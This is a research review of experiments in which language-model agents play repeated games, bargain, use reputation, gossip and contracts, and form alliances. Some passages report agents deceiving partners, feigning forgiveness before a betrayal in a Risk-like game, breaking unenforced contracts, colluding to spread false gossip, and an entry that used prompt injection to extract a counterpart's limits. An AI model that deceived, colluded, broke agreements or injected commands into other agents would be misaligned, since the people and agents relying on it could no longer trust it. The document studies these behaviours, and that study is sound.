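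Besides the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the agents played three games. In the public goods game, each of three players keeps 1 point or puts it into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Two players who both say 5 get 5 each, but one could get 6 by saying 4, and the same incentive to go lower applies until both say 2. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to make a large investment, while a receiver decides whether to share the proceeds.

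Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. Applying the same scale to each game gives this table:

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Same partner | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
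| New partners, plain record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| New partners, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The plain record lists a partner's recent games. The fuller record adds the earlier games of the players that partner met, and of the players those players had met.

The trust game somewhat inflates these averages. The investor and receiver together get 20 points whenever the investor makes the large investment, even if the receiver keeps everything, and 8 points otherwise. The combined score therefore measures how often investors made the large investment, not whether receivers shared.

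These models' defection in single-round games is compatible with their cooperation in repeated games, so it isn't by itself evidence that they are bad partners. In a single prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more and has no later consequences, while in a repeated one at δ = 0.8, steady cooperation with a grim trigger partner earns more. An agent that only maximizes points should defect in the first game and cooperate in the second. The change from 0.10 to 0.77 is what we would expect of a strategic cooperator. GPT-4o was the exception, cooperating about half the time in most of the single-round games.

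A model that follows surface patterns might also defect in single games and cooperate in repeated ones, because textbooks describe both behaviours for the prisoner's dilemma. The neutral labels make the game harder to recognise but don't disguise its payoffs. In one of the reasoning samples that Tewolde and colleagues print, Gemini 3 Flash calls the game "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma". The models did much worse in the repeated traveller's dilemma, which is less famous but also has more options and takes more steps of reasoning.

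### Mediators and contracts

Mediators and contracts produced the most cooperation, and neither depends on the players having future games. A mediator is a program that plays for anyone who delegates the decision to it. Its plan is public and may depend on how many players delegate. Suppose it cooperates if both players in a prisoner's dilemma delegate and defects if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than playing for yourself. If your partner delegates, you get 2 points by delegating too and at most 1 by playing for yourself. If your partner doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for you, which is the best you could have done anyway.

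Under a contract, players transfer points to each other depending on their actions. Suppose both players sign one under which anyone who defects must give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 3 − 2 = 1 point, compared with 2 for cooperating. If the partner defects, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2 points, compared with 1 − 2 + 2 = 1 for defecting. A selfish player should therefore cooperate whatever it expects its partner to do.

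The agents designed these arrangements themselves. Each proposed a mediator or contract, all of them voted, and one of the most widely approved proposals took effect. A contract also required every player to sign. Most proposals were good. In the public goods game, for example, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation the best choice whatever the others did. Mediators scored lower than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate to sound mediators. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best action but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

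The program also collected the contract payments automatically, an advantage that real contracts often lack. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested contracts that agents could break. A supplier and a customer negotiated a catering contract in ordinary language and then carried it out over several weeks. When their partners kept to the contract, the agents broke it in 16% to 90% of episodes. Telling them not to, or describing institutional incentives to comply, reduced this to between 2.8% and 13.1%, although the agents also earned much less. The score of 0.80 therefore shows that models understand enforced incentives, but it is weak evidence that they would keep an agreement to protect their reputation.

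### Selecting the successful agents

Users tend to replace agents that do badly, so Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the better models spread. The calculation starts with equal shares of the six models and, in each of 1,000 steps, increases the shares of those that score above average. It uses the payoffs the models earned in the experiment, and the models don't learn or play again.

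| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removes the remaining cooperators in single games, because defectors exploit them, but in repeated games it removes agents that can't sustain cooperation, and the survivors do well with each other. A model can do well at first by exploiting weak partners, then decline as those partners disappear. Qwen3-30B fell from second best to second worst in this way in the public goods game with contracts.

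Tewolde and colleagues could not run this calculation for the reputation records, because it needs a separate payoff for each combination of models and the agents kept changing partners. We therefore don't know whether selection would have increased cooperation among strangers. In the donor game, where successful strategies did spread, cooperation grew reliably only in some groups of Claude agents.

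### Where the models used records badly

The reputation results fit strategic behaviour much less well than the results with fixed partners do. Tewolde and colleagues prove that a fuller record can support cooperation between selfish players if δ is high enough, and that a plain record can do so under a weaker definition of equilibrium. Yet the plain record produced only about half the gain that a fixed partner did, and the fuller record produced even less.

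Part of the gap between games with fixed partners and games with changing partners makes sense. A victim has an obvious reason to punish a defector it will meet again, but when partners change, strangers have to punish the defector on the victim's behalf. A few defectors can also spoil the games of many agents, and many records soon contain defections that are hard to judge.

The disadvantage of fuller records is more surprising, given Ann's problem with Bo, but it came largely from the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record did better than the plain one in two of the five combinations of δ and record length that Tewolde and colleagues tried. These results are evidence that the extra information did not help, but only weak evidence that it did harm.

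The models may have had trouble reading the histories. One sample prompt lists 14 past games, several of them twice, in histories nested inside other histories. Donors in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment saw at most three donations in a row. When they cut this to one, cooperation grew less among Claude agents and disappeared among Gemini agents. Vallinder and Hughes had also tried much longer histories, and found informally that the models couldn't use them. Information about a partner's earlier partners can therefore help when it is short enough.

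The results for δ appear to be even stronger evidence against strategic cooperation. With plain records in the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoffs imply that agents cooperated 54% of the time at δ = 0.7, 41% at δ = 0.8 and 32% at δ = 0.9. A longer expected future should make a good record more valuable. If a defection stays visible for three rounds and the defector loses 1 point in each, avoiding it is worthwhile when δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, or from about δ = 0.54. A strategic cooperator would therefore have cooperated at all three values, and the theory does not explain the decline.

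The scoring may partly explain the decline. Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the chance of reaching it, so early rounds count for more when δ is low. Suppose agents cooperate 80% of the time in round 1 and 35% of the time afterwards, whatever δ is. Their weighted average over 15 rounds would still be 49% at δ = 0.7 and 41% at δ = 0.9. The agents did tend to cooperate more at the start, so the weighting probably explains some of the decline. The trend is also uneven. The figures were 47%, 36% and 41% with fuller records, and only two of the six models earned less at each step with plain ones. The safest reading is that the agents largely ignored δ over this range.

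Agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, so they did use the record. But they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. We would expect the opposite if agents were rewarding good conduct. If they were protecting their own records, the partner's history should hardly matter, because a defection looks equally bad in a plain record whoever the partner was.

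The explanation may be strategic. Only in the first round does every agent have a clean record. Later, an agent may have damaged its own record by defecting against a defector, which leaves it less to protect. It may also have learned that most of the others defect. But this can't explain why all models except the two versions of Gemini defected or undercut 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. An agent that wants a good reputation has little reason to start that way, unless it already expects the others to defect regardless.

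### The reasons the agents gave

The agents' written reasoning looks more strategic than these choices. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 check each explanation for 15 kinds of reason. The agents' most common reasons for cooperating under the various arrangements were to maximise their own points and to play an equilibrium. With repeated games and records, they also often wrote about trust and influencing others. They almost never mentioned fairness or social norms.

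This fits the idea that the models cooperate when they see a selfish reason to. They cited self-interest both when they defected in single games and when they cooperated under contracts, so the different incentives seem to have changed their conclusion. But the prompt had told them to maximise their own points, so explanations that repeat this instruction are weak evidence of what produced their choices. GPT-5.2, the judge, was also one of the models under test, so it was not entirely independent.

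The agents' explanations suggest why reputation failed. When partners changed, 58% of explanations mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, the highest share under any arrangement. Some explanations mentioned reciprocity when partners were fixed, but none did when agents had records of new partners' past behaviour. The agents may have understood that cooperation could benefit them in principle but not trusted strangers to reward it; with a contract, they didn't have to predict anyone's behaviour.

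Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, propose a more direct test of whether an agent protects its record. They tell the agent either that future partners will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous, and compare how often it cooperates in each case. They vary the partner's reputation separately, because an agent may respond to other players' records without protecting its own. Tewolde and colleagues' comparison of fixed and changing partners can't separate the two.

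### Gossip among agents that never meet again

Zhu and colleagues' results fit strategic reputation-building much better. Their agents played the donation game described above, aiming to maximise their own long-term payoff. In one condition, only the recipient learned what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. The table shows how often donors gave when agents were told in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely.

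| Model | No gossip | Public gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as reasoning models. When the game had a known last round, these four mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some of the chat models still gave often. Cooperation also generally rose with the discount factor, especially among the reasoning models. The reasoning models therefore passed three of the tests for a strategic cooperator, by responding to the loss of the record, a known last round and the value of future rounds.

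Reasoning and chat models differ less clearly than Zhu and colleagues suggest. Like the reasoning models, two of the four chat models never gave without gossip, and three of the four gave more often with gossip than the reasoning models Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B did. The results for those two reasoning models varied widely between runs, so some of their groups probably reached the equilibrium where nobody gives.

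One reason these agents responded to δ, while those of Tewolde and colleagues didn't, is that the prompts here gave more help. In a related market game, where sellers choose the quality of their product and buyers post reviews, the prompt describes each agent as "self-interested, far-sighted, rational". It also tells sellers that reviews may affect how others treat them, and instructs them to consider whether deviating would increase their total payoff. An agent that does this is following instructions, although it still has to reach the right answer. Similarly, Jung and colleagues found that briefly reminding small reasoning models to maximise their total over all rounds made several of them more willing to return cooperation when playing repeatedly with one partner. The models may be able to take the future into account but not do so reliably unless prompted.

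The groups also differed. Zhu and colleagues got their main results from groups in which every agent ran on the same model, and agents that reason alike may settle on the same rule more easily. Tewolde and colleagues mixed weak and strong models, and their agents could meet a former partner again by chance.

The form of the record may also matter. A recipient's complaint includes a judgement, while anyone reading a list of past moves has to work out who was to blame. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they also told the agents which number meant good conduct. Even with that explanation, several models did worse than they had with the messages.

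Gossip has no direct effect on payoffs, so agents could also use it to deceive. A recipient has little to gain from lying about a donor it won't meet again, but two allies might praise each other. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding two agents that always refused to give, praised each other and made false complaints about the others. With most models, the other agents still earned more than these two, because they compared the public messages with their own experience and stopped giving to the pair that kept refusing.

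## The same parties negotiating again and again

Companies often negotiate with the same partners for years. A buyer that presses its supplier hard this month may get less help when goods are scarce, but one that gives in too easily may face tougher demands next time. The prisoner's dilemma captures only part of this problem because its players have no terms to negotiate. Experiments that add such terms are recent, and the main ones date from 2026.

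### Deals with several issues

Teachers of negotiation have long used role-play exercises in which each party gets a private score sheet. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts one of these scorable games for language models. Six parties discuss a project such as an airport and have to settle five issues, each with three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals. A party's score for a deal is the sum of its scores for the chosen options, up to 100. Each party also has a minimum score, which usually equals its walk-away value. The party behind the project makes the final proposal. The deal succeeds if it meets the minimum scores of at least five parties, including the proposer and the project's funder. Only about 55 of the possible deals do this.

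Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, use a version with five parties and four options per issue. One party is SkyDrop, a delivery company that wants a city to approve small freight hubs. In one game its walk-away value is 62, and it has this score sheet:

| Issue | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community access | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
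| Workforce transition | 26 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Deployment footprint | 10 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Environmental and noise controls | 3 | 0 | 44 | 27 |
| Operating economics | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

SkyDrop gets 100 points if it gets its favourite option on every issue. Suppose a neighbourhood group insists on option 4 for environmental and noise controls. If SkyDrop agrees, it gets 83 points, which is still more than the 62 it would get without a deal. It could also accept option 4 on workforce transition and still get 68. But if it accepted option 1 on environmental controls, it would get at most 59, so it should reject the deal. As with the shared pizza, both sides can gain if each gives way on the issues it cares less about.

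Abdelnabi and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier. With its best prompt, GPT-4 reached a deal in 81% of games, while GPT-3.5 never got above 20%. Each game was independent of the others, so the agents had no reputation to protect or record of earlier games to consult.

### Twenty negotiations with a hidden obstructor

Sarker and colleagues had the same five parties negotiate 20 times in a row, each time over a new project. In each negotiation, the parties take turns proposing a complete deal, for up to 15 rounds. The others vote without seeing one another's votes. A deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's own.

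SkyDrop and the city's transport department are hard bargainers. A neighbourhood coalition and a couriers' guild are more pragmatic, with instructions to take any deal that beats their walk-away value and includes one or two of their favourite options. The fifth party, an aviation safety board, secretly does best if there is no deal, but has to behave like a sincere negotiator. It can't block a deal alone. Of the 1,024 possible deals, between 8 and 10 are good enough for all four honest parties, who could pass any of them without the safety board. A second setting uses different scores and has SkyDrop as the only hard bargainer.

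The agents' only memory of earlier negotiations is a private trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties, which starts at 0.5. They do not see the transcripts. After each negotiation, an agent reads the public record and updates its scores in one of three ways. With the free-form method, it judges each party by its own criteria, and the new score is 70% of the old one plus 30% of the new judgement. If it rates the safety board at 0.1 after the first negotiation, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.38. The rubric method replaces the free judgement with five measures, such as how often a party's rejection made a deal fail.

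The third method, the beta reputation system, leaves less to the model. The agent only counts good and bad conduct, such as a kept commitment or an unexplained change of demands, and a program calculates the score as

(*G* + 1)/(*G* + *B* + 2),

where *G* and *B* are the accumulated good and bad evidence. Each negotiation adds at most one unit of evidence, and older evidence loses 10% of its weight each time. A party that behaves well throughout rises from 0.5 to 0.67 after one negotiation and to 0.74 after two.

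This experiment is a better test of whether agents use other parties' reputations than of whether they protect their own. The agents know that the others keep reputation scores on them, but each honest party's instructions are to get the highest score it can in the current negotiation. An agent that gave up points now for better treatment later would be going beyond those instructions.

### Knowing the obstructor without getting more deals

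Most of the results concern Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast, neither of which is among the strongest models of 2026. With two hard bargainers, agents were good at identifying the safety board as the obstructor. By the fifth negotiation, they trusted the board less than they trusted any honest party in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and method. Guessing would produce this result 25% of the time.

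Some agents mistook stubbornness for reliability. In one set of Grok's free-form assessments, the hard bargainers gave the safety board an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from the pragmatic parties. Hard bargainers often took the board's steady rejections as a sign that it was predictable, while pragmatic agents saw them as unwillingness to cooperate. But the same parties always held the same roles, so the gap may partly reflect other differences between the parties.

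Good scores alone did not lead to more agreements. Some agents got only their scores and a definition of trust. Others were also told how to use the scores: settle with trusted parties, doubt the motives of distrusted ones, and stop seeking the vote of a party that would never agree. The table shows how often negotiations using the free-form method ended in a deal.

| | No scores | Real scores | Real scores and advice | Random scores and advice | All scores at 0.5 and advice |
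|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% | 46.5% | 36.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 45.0% | 68.5% | 55.5% | 49.0% |
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 46.5% | 41.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 48.5% | 52.5% | 33.5% | 31.0% |

Without advice, trust scores did not significantly raise agreement for either model, whichever method the agents used. With advice, Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than that of agents without scores. Gemini's ranged from 2 points lower to 16 points higher, even though its trust scores were more accurate. In Grok's free-form games with advice, the honest parties' average gain over their walk-away values also rose, by 28% with two hard bargainers and by 45% with one.

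### Separating better scores from better use

Advice might help agents judge their partners more accurately, or it might help them make better use of the judgements they already had. To tell these apart, Sarker and colleagues saved the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that did get advice. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 points for the free-form scores, 28 for the rubric scores and 30.5 for the beta reputation scores. This was nearly the whole benefit of the advice, so the scores formed without advice were already good enough to support many more deals.

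The researchers call the lost deals the trust–agreement gap, which is the difference between a model's agreement rate and the highest rate it could reach with the same trust scores. The replay gives a minimum for this gap because nobody can try every possible instruction. With two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and could be due to chance.

The largest gains are also partly due to a low baseline. Grok agents with beta reputation scores but no advice agreed in 35.5% of negotiations, compared with 45.5% for those with no scores. Part of the 30.5-point gain therefore reversed harm that the unexplained scores seem to have done. Compared with agents that had no scores, the replay improved agreement by 16 to 20.5 points.

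The table includes random and fixed scores to test whether the advice would have helped with any scores. Neither significantly improved on having no scores. Random scores are the better comparison, because when every score is fixed at 0.5, the advice to settle with trusted parties applies to nobody. That may explain why agreement usually fell with fixed scores. With one hard bargainer, real scores beat random ones by 13 points for Grok and 19 for Gemini. With two, Grok's advantage was only 4 to 7 points across the three methods, which is weaker evidence that the information in the scores mattered.

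### Why acceptable offers failed

The hard bargainers caused many of the failures. Without trust scores, and with two hard bargainers at the table, Gemini's rejected 72% of the offers that beat their walk-away value, and Grok's rejected 81%. The researchers had instructed them to hold out, so we shouldn't read this as a natural taste for conflict. Their instructions were to reject by default any deal that barely beat the minimum, and not to be swayed by pressure or a running clock. They could settle for a modest deal only if they had good evidence that those particular parties would concede nothing more.

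The advice on trust gives such a reason, namely that a modest deal backed by highly trusted parties is probably close to the best available. Some of Grok's improvement may therefore have come from its ability to connect two instructions rather than from valuing its relationship with the other parties.

Even so, the role doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the same instructions and rejected 58% of acceptable offers in its hard-bargainer roles, yet its negotiations ended in a deal 94.5% of the time, usually by about the seventh round. Advice and beta reputation scores couldn't raise such a high agreement rate, but they reduced those rejections to 47% and led to deals one round earlier on average.

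Gemini and Grok often failed at counting votes. If the safety board is sure to reject a deal, any other rejection makes it fail, so each honest party effectively has a veto. With two hard bargainers and trust scores, about 90% of Gemini's failed negotiations, and up to 48% of Grok's, included a deal that would have satisfied every honest party but failed because one hard bargainer also rejected it. That hard bargainer usually knew who the obstructor was, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive.

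In one example, an agent that trusted the proposer turned down a deal worth 77 points in the hope of getting 92. If its walk-away value was 67, accepting would have gained it 10 points and the better deal 25, so holding out made sense only if the chance of getting the better deal was at least 40%. About half of all negotiations ended without a deal, so expecting those odds was optimistic.

The agents also used trust to decide whose offers to refuse. Among offers that beat their walk-away value, they accepted those from highly trusted proposers 9 to 40 percentage points more often than those from distrusted ones. This makes less sense here than in ordinary trade, where a coffee buyer might get bad beans from a dishonest seller. The program applies an agreed deal exactly as written, so the deal is worth the same whoever proposes it. The proposer's character matters only as a clue to whether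 a better deal might follow.

A model can also bargain poorly while reaching agreement often. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of negotiations, but in about two thirds of them at least one party accepted less than its walk-away value. The honest parties gained an average of 4.8 points each, compared with 17.5 for DeepSeek. Sarker and colleagues focused on Gemini and Grok because both models usually accepted no less than their walk-away values and still had room to improve.

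### Alliances without enforcement

In most real relationships, partners can break their agreements. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a conquest game modelled on the board game Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages to trade information, agree not to attack, or ask for troops. A player can also place up to two troops per turn on an opponent's land as a favour. The game doesn't enforce promises, and only one player can win.

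The researchers ran games among six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and had 40 people play against the models. The table compares how the people, the mixed group of models and Gemini 3.1 Pro played from the same 82 starting positions.

| | People | Mixed models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Conversations that ended in a deal | 73.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
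| Promises kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |
| Promises of troops given, per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Promises of troops received, per deal | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Models made deals more readily than people and promised more help. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the difference is statistically clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini won about as often as people did while keeping more of its promises, so a reliable negotiator could still win. Gemini was not especially honest, though, as its private notes revealed deception in 31% of its negotiations, according to GPT-5.2, which judged the transcripts.

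Players can sometimes keep a promise without giving anything up. A player that agrees not to attack a distant opponent, for example, may have had no plan to attack it anyway. The share of promises kept counts these promises the same as ones that required the player to pass up an opportunity, so it doesn't measure how much the agents would give up for a good relationship.

One game shows how an agent can use a relationship and then abandon it. The Yellow player hid its true goal from Blue early on and allied with Blue and Green. It then turned against Green by persuading Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow in the middle of the game, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and revived the alliance to get more troops. On turn 17, Yellow attacked Blue and won. A player that valued the relationship might also have chosen not to retaliate immediately, but Yellow waited to make its own betrayal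 more profitable.

O'Neill and colleagues tested what helps an agent win by giving agents extra instructions and comparing these agents with the ordinary mix of models across 162 starting positions.

| Change | Games won | Promises kept | Negotiations with deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 70.6% | 21.1% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% | – | – |
| Always return to one partner | 16.7% | 77.0% | 7.4% |
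| Propose more favourable deals for itself | 30.9% | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Ask for more troops | 30.9% | 69.6% | 22.9% |
| Deceive when necessary | 32.7% | 62.2% | 83.0% |

Agents clearly gained from being able to negotiate. They also won more often when told to deceive others, so their opponents did not punish dishonesty enough to cancel the gain. That gain may not come from broken promises, because the instruction also asked agents to convince others that helping them was in everyone's interest, which could win games through better persuasion. The number of promises kept fell only moderately, and agents that simply asked for more troops won nearly as often while keeping almost as many promises as before.

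Loyal agents, which were instructed to return to the same partner "regardless of circumstances", kept more of their promises. O'Neill and colleagues take this as a sign that repeated contact makes partners more reliable, but a simpler explanation is that the agents were following their instruction. Loyal agents also seemed to win less often than agents without extra instructions, although that difference could be due to chance.

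The game rewards betrayal more than many business relationships do. Every alliance has to end before somebody wins, and each player gets only six or seven turns on average. Players also start the next game with no record of how they behaved in the last one. A supplier that expects to sell to the same customer for years has much more to lose by betraying that customer.

### Coding agents that share a machine

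*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studies negotiation between agents that also have other work to do. Five coding agents each have to rebuild a different computer program, and they need time on a single shared machine to run commands. Each agent has its own deadline, normally 25 minutes per task, and 1,000 credits to bid for a place in the queue. The agents state their bids and can exchange private messages, then vote on the order. Waiting counts against an agent's deadline, so an agent that lets another go first has less time for its own task. The same agents negotiate repeatedly within each task and again in later tasks, with notes and reports carried over between tasks.

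Kumar and colleagues used language models as judges to sort the agents' conduct into 21 categories. One is reputation preservation, in which an agent considers how others will later view its choice. The table gives the share of negotiation rounds in the first task that showed each kind of conduct. A dash means the judges found none.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
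| Protecting a reputation | 30% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Trading present for future favours | 19% | 13% | 18% | 21% |
| Staying loyal to an ally at a cost | 11% | 1% | 6% | 9% |
| Cheap talk | 8% | 11% | 13% | 3% |
| Playing rivals off against each other | – | – | – | under 1% |
| Favouring an ally over an equal claim | 2% | 3% | – | 6% |

The judges found concern for reputation only in Claude Opus 5, which showed it much more often than it used cheap talk. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.6 and gpt-oss-120b) mostly relied on simple rules such as letting the shortest job go first, although gpt-oss-120b used cheap talk in 15% of rounds. More reasoning effort made GPT-5.6 Luna's tactics more varied but did not lead it to protect its reputation or form alliances.

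Cheap talk here includes any claim that an agent can make without giving anything up and that others can't check, such as describing a place it was bound to lose as a generous concession. Such a claim may mislead without being a lie. The clearest form of deception on the list, giving two rivals inconsistent information so that they can't coordinate, was very rare. But the list has no general category for lies or broken promises, so the low figure is not evidence that the agents were honest.

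Some agents did give something up to keep their commitments. In one round, two GLM-5.3 agents both bid 350 credits for 240 seconds on the machine. One argued that it should go first, then gave way because of a promise from an earlier round. Waiting those 240 seconds would use up 16% of a 25-minute deadline. In a different case, an agent voted as it had promised because this was good for its reputation, but it expected the other votes to put it in the place it wanted anyway. It called this "slightly sneaky but honest". Both agents protected their reputations, but only the GLM-5.3 agent that gave way seems to have sacrificed anything to do so.

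With memory, GLM-5.3 traded favours in 18% of rounds, formed alliances in 27% and protected its reputation in 6%. Without memory, all three fell to zero. A strategic cooperator would react in the same way, but the agents' instructions also differed. The prompt forbids agents without a history to act as though anyone had said anything in an earlier round, and encourages agents with a history to study it for arguments that persuade the others. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the change came from the agents' own view of the future.

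Relationships also weakened as the work went on. Between the first and last quarters of a run, the typical winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits among GLM-5.3 agents and from 300 to 875 among Kimi K3 agents, as the agents turned from exchanging favours to outbidding each other. This resembles players who stop cooperating near the end of a game, but the rules could also explain it. Unspent credits expire after each task, so agents may have learned to spend them. Agents also received reports between tasks urging them to drop any strategy that had not led to a finished program, and no agent finished one in the first task.

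Kumar and colleagues have not established whether these relationships helped the agents as a group, but such relationships can hurt outsiders. Two agents that take turns at the front of the queue may both save time and credits, but a third agent with an equally good claim may have to wait longer, much as customers pay more when sellers agree not to undercut each other.

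## Single negotiations: tournaments, matches with people and a real marketplace

In many experiments, language model agents negotiate a single deal with a partner they will never meet again. These experiments are a useful comparison for repeated negotiations, because courtesy and concessions can't earn an agent better treatment from that partner later. If an agent is just as generous in a single negotiation as in a series, its generosity in the series is poor evidence that it is trying to protect its reputation.

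Suppose a seller won't go below 60 dollars and the buyer offers 80. The seller can accept and gain 20, or insist on 90, which the buyer will accept with probability *p*. In a single negotiation, insisting has the higher expected gain if 30*p* is more than 20, or *p* is above 0.67. If the seller also expects to gain 40 dollars from later trade with this buyer, and would lose that trade if the negotiation failed, insisting is better only if 70*p* is more than 60, or *p* is above 0.86. A strategic seller that sees a 75% chance of success should therefore insist on 90 in a single negotiation but accept 80 when it expects the later trade.

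An agent may still concede to a stranger to save a deal or beat a rival's offer, or because it is following instructions, copying human text or making a mistake.

### A tournament between written instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, report on a competition at MIT in which people wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every entry ran on GPT-4o mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in both roles. The preliminary round had 254 entries and the final had 197, for a total of 180,098 negotiations.

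In the final, the agents negotiated a chair's price, a rental contract and a job offer. The contract and the job offer involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. An agent that failed to reach a deal gained nothing in the chair negotiation and got 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the other two.

The researchers measured warmth by having GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 on how much it emphasised being friendly, sympathetic and understanding. One researcher independently rated some of the instructions as a check. GPT-4.5 also scored each set for dominance, or assertiveness.

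Warm agents reached more deals, and the agents they negotiated with were more satisfied afterwards. In negotiations with several issues, warm agents also earned more points and created more joint value. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones and did not create significantly more value. Dominant agents claimed more in the deals they made.

Warm agents could earn fewer points per deal and still score higher on average, because they failed less often and a failed negotiation earned far less than a deal. Suppose a warm agent closes 95% of its negotiations for an average of 1,900 points, while a cold one closes 80% for an average of 2,100. If each failure earns 500 points, the warm agent averages 1,830 points and the cold one 1,780. Warmth can therefore raise an agent's average score even if the two sides never meet again. In Walsh's article *The surprising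 power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says he expects warmth to matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however rudely the other behaves.

It's less clear why warmth produced deals. In the chair negotiation, each agent knew the price at which it could trade with a used furniture store instead. An agent that cared only about money would take any offer better than the store's, whatever its tone. GPT-4o mini may have responded to friendly language as people do, or the warm agents may have made better offers, which would also explain why they earned less per deal. The entrants wrote their own instructions, so friendly wording probably often came with a willingness to concede and other differences in quality. Persuasive wording didn't help sellers in Galat and Rizoiu's randomised test, which is a reason to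 suspect that the offers mattered more than the tone.

The competition also gave its entrants a reason to be warm, because it scored the impression an agent left on its counterpart as well as the value it claimed and created and the number of messages it needed. After each negotiation, the counterpart rated the fairness of the process, its satisfaction with the outcome and the quality of the relationship. These ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of people who negotiated with the agents.

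This score partly substituted for the reputation that agents would build in a series of negotiations. An entry called Inject+Voss used prompt injection, slipping commands into its messages to make the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer. Whenever the other agent then proposed worse terms, Inject+Voss asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" It was among the best at claiming value, but it ranked in the bottom 12% of entries for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall result. In an ordinary one-time sale, it would have kept the money without a penalty.

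The entry that earned the most points in the negotiations with several issues told its agent to prepare before making any offer. The agent worked out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted, and kept these notes hidden. Its counterparts were the second most satisfied. The agent may have pleased them by giving way on lower-priority issues, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that it was generous.

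### People and models trading the same chips

People wrote the MIT agents' strategies. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead gave their models little more than the rules and compared them with 216 people. In each game, three players started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had a private value for each of the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. The players took turns, nine in all, to offer chips of one colour for chips of another, and the other two accepted or declined each offer. The human players kept the value they gained.

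The researchers then replayed the same games with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. Each Bayesian agent is a conventional program that lists the values its opponents might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, then removes any values that don't fit the response.

The Bayesian agents gained the most in every version of the game, reaching 74% of the possible surplus in the simplest one. People did about as well as GPT-4o and significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Prompting the models to compare several proposals before choosing one made no significant difference.

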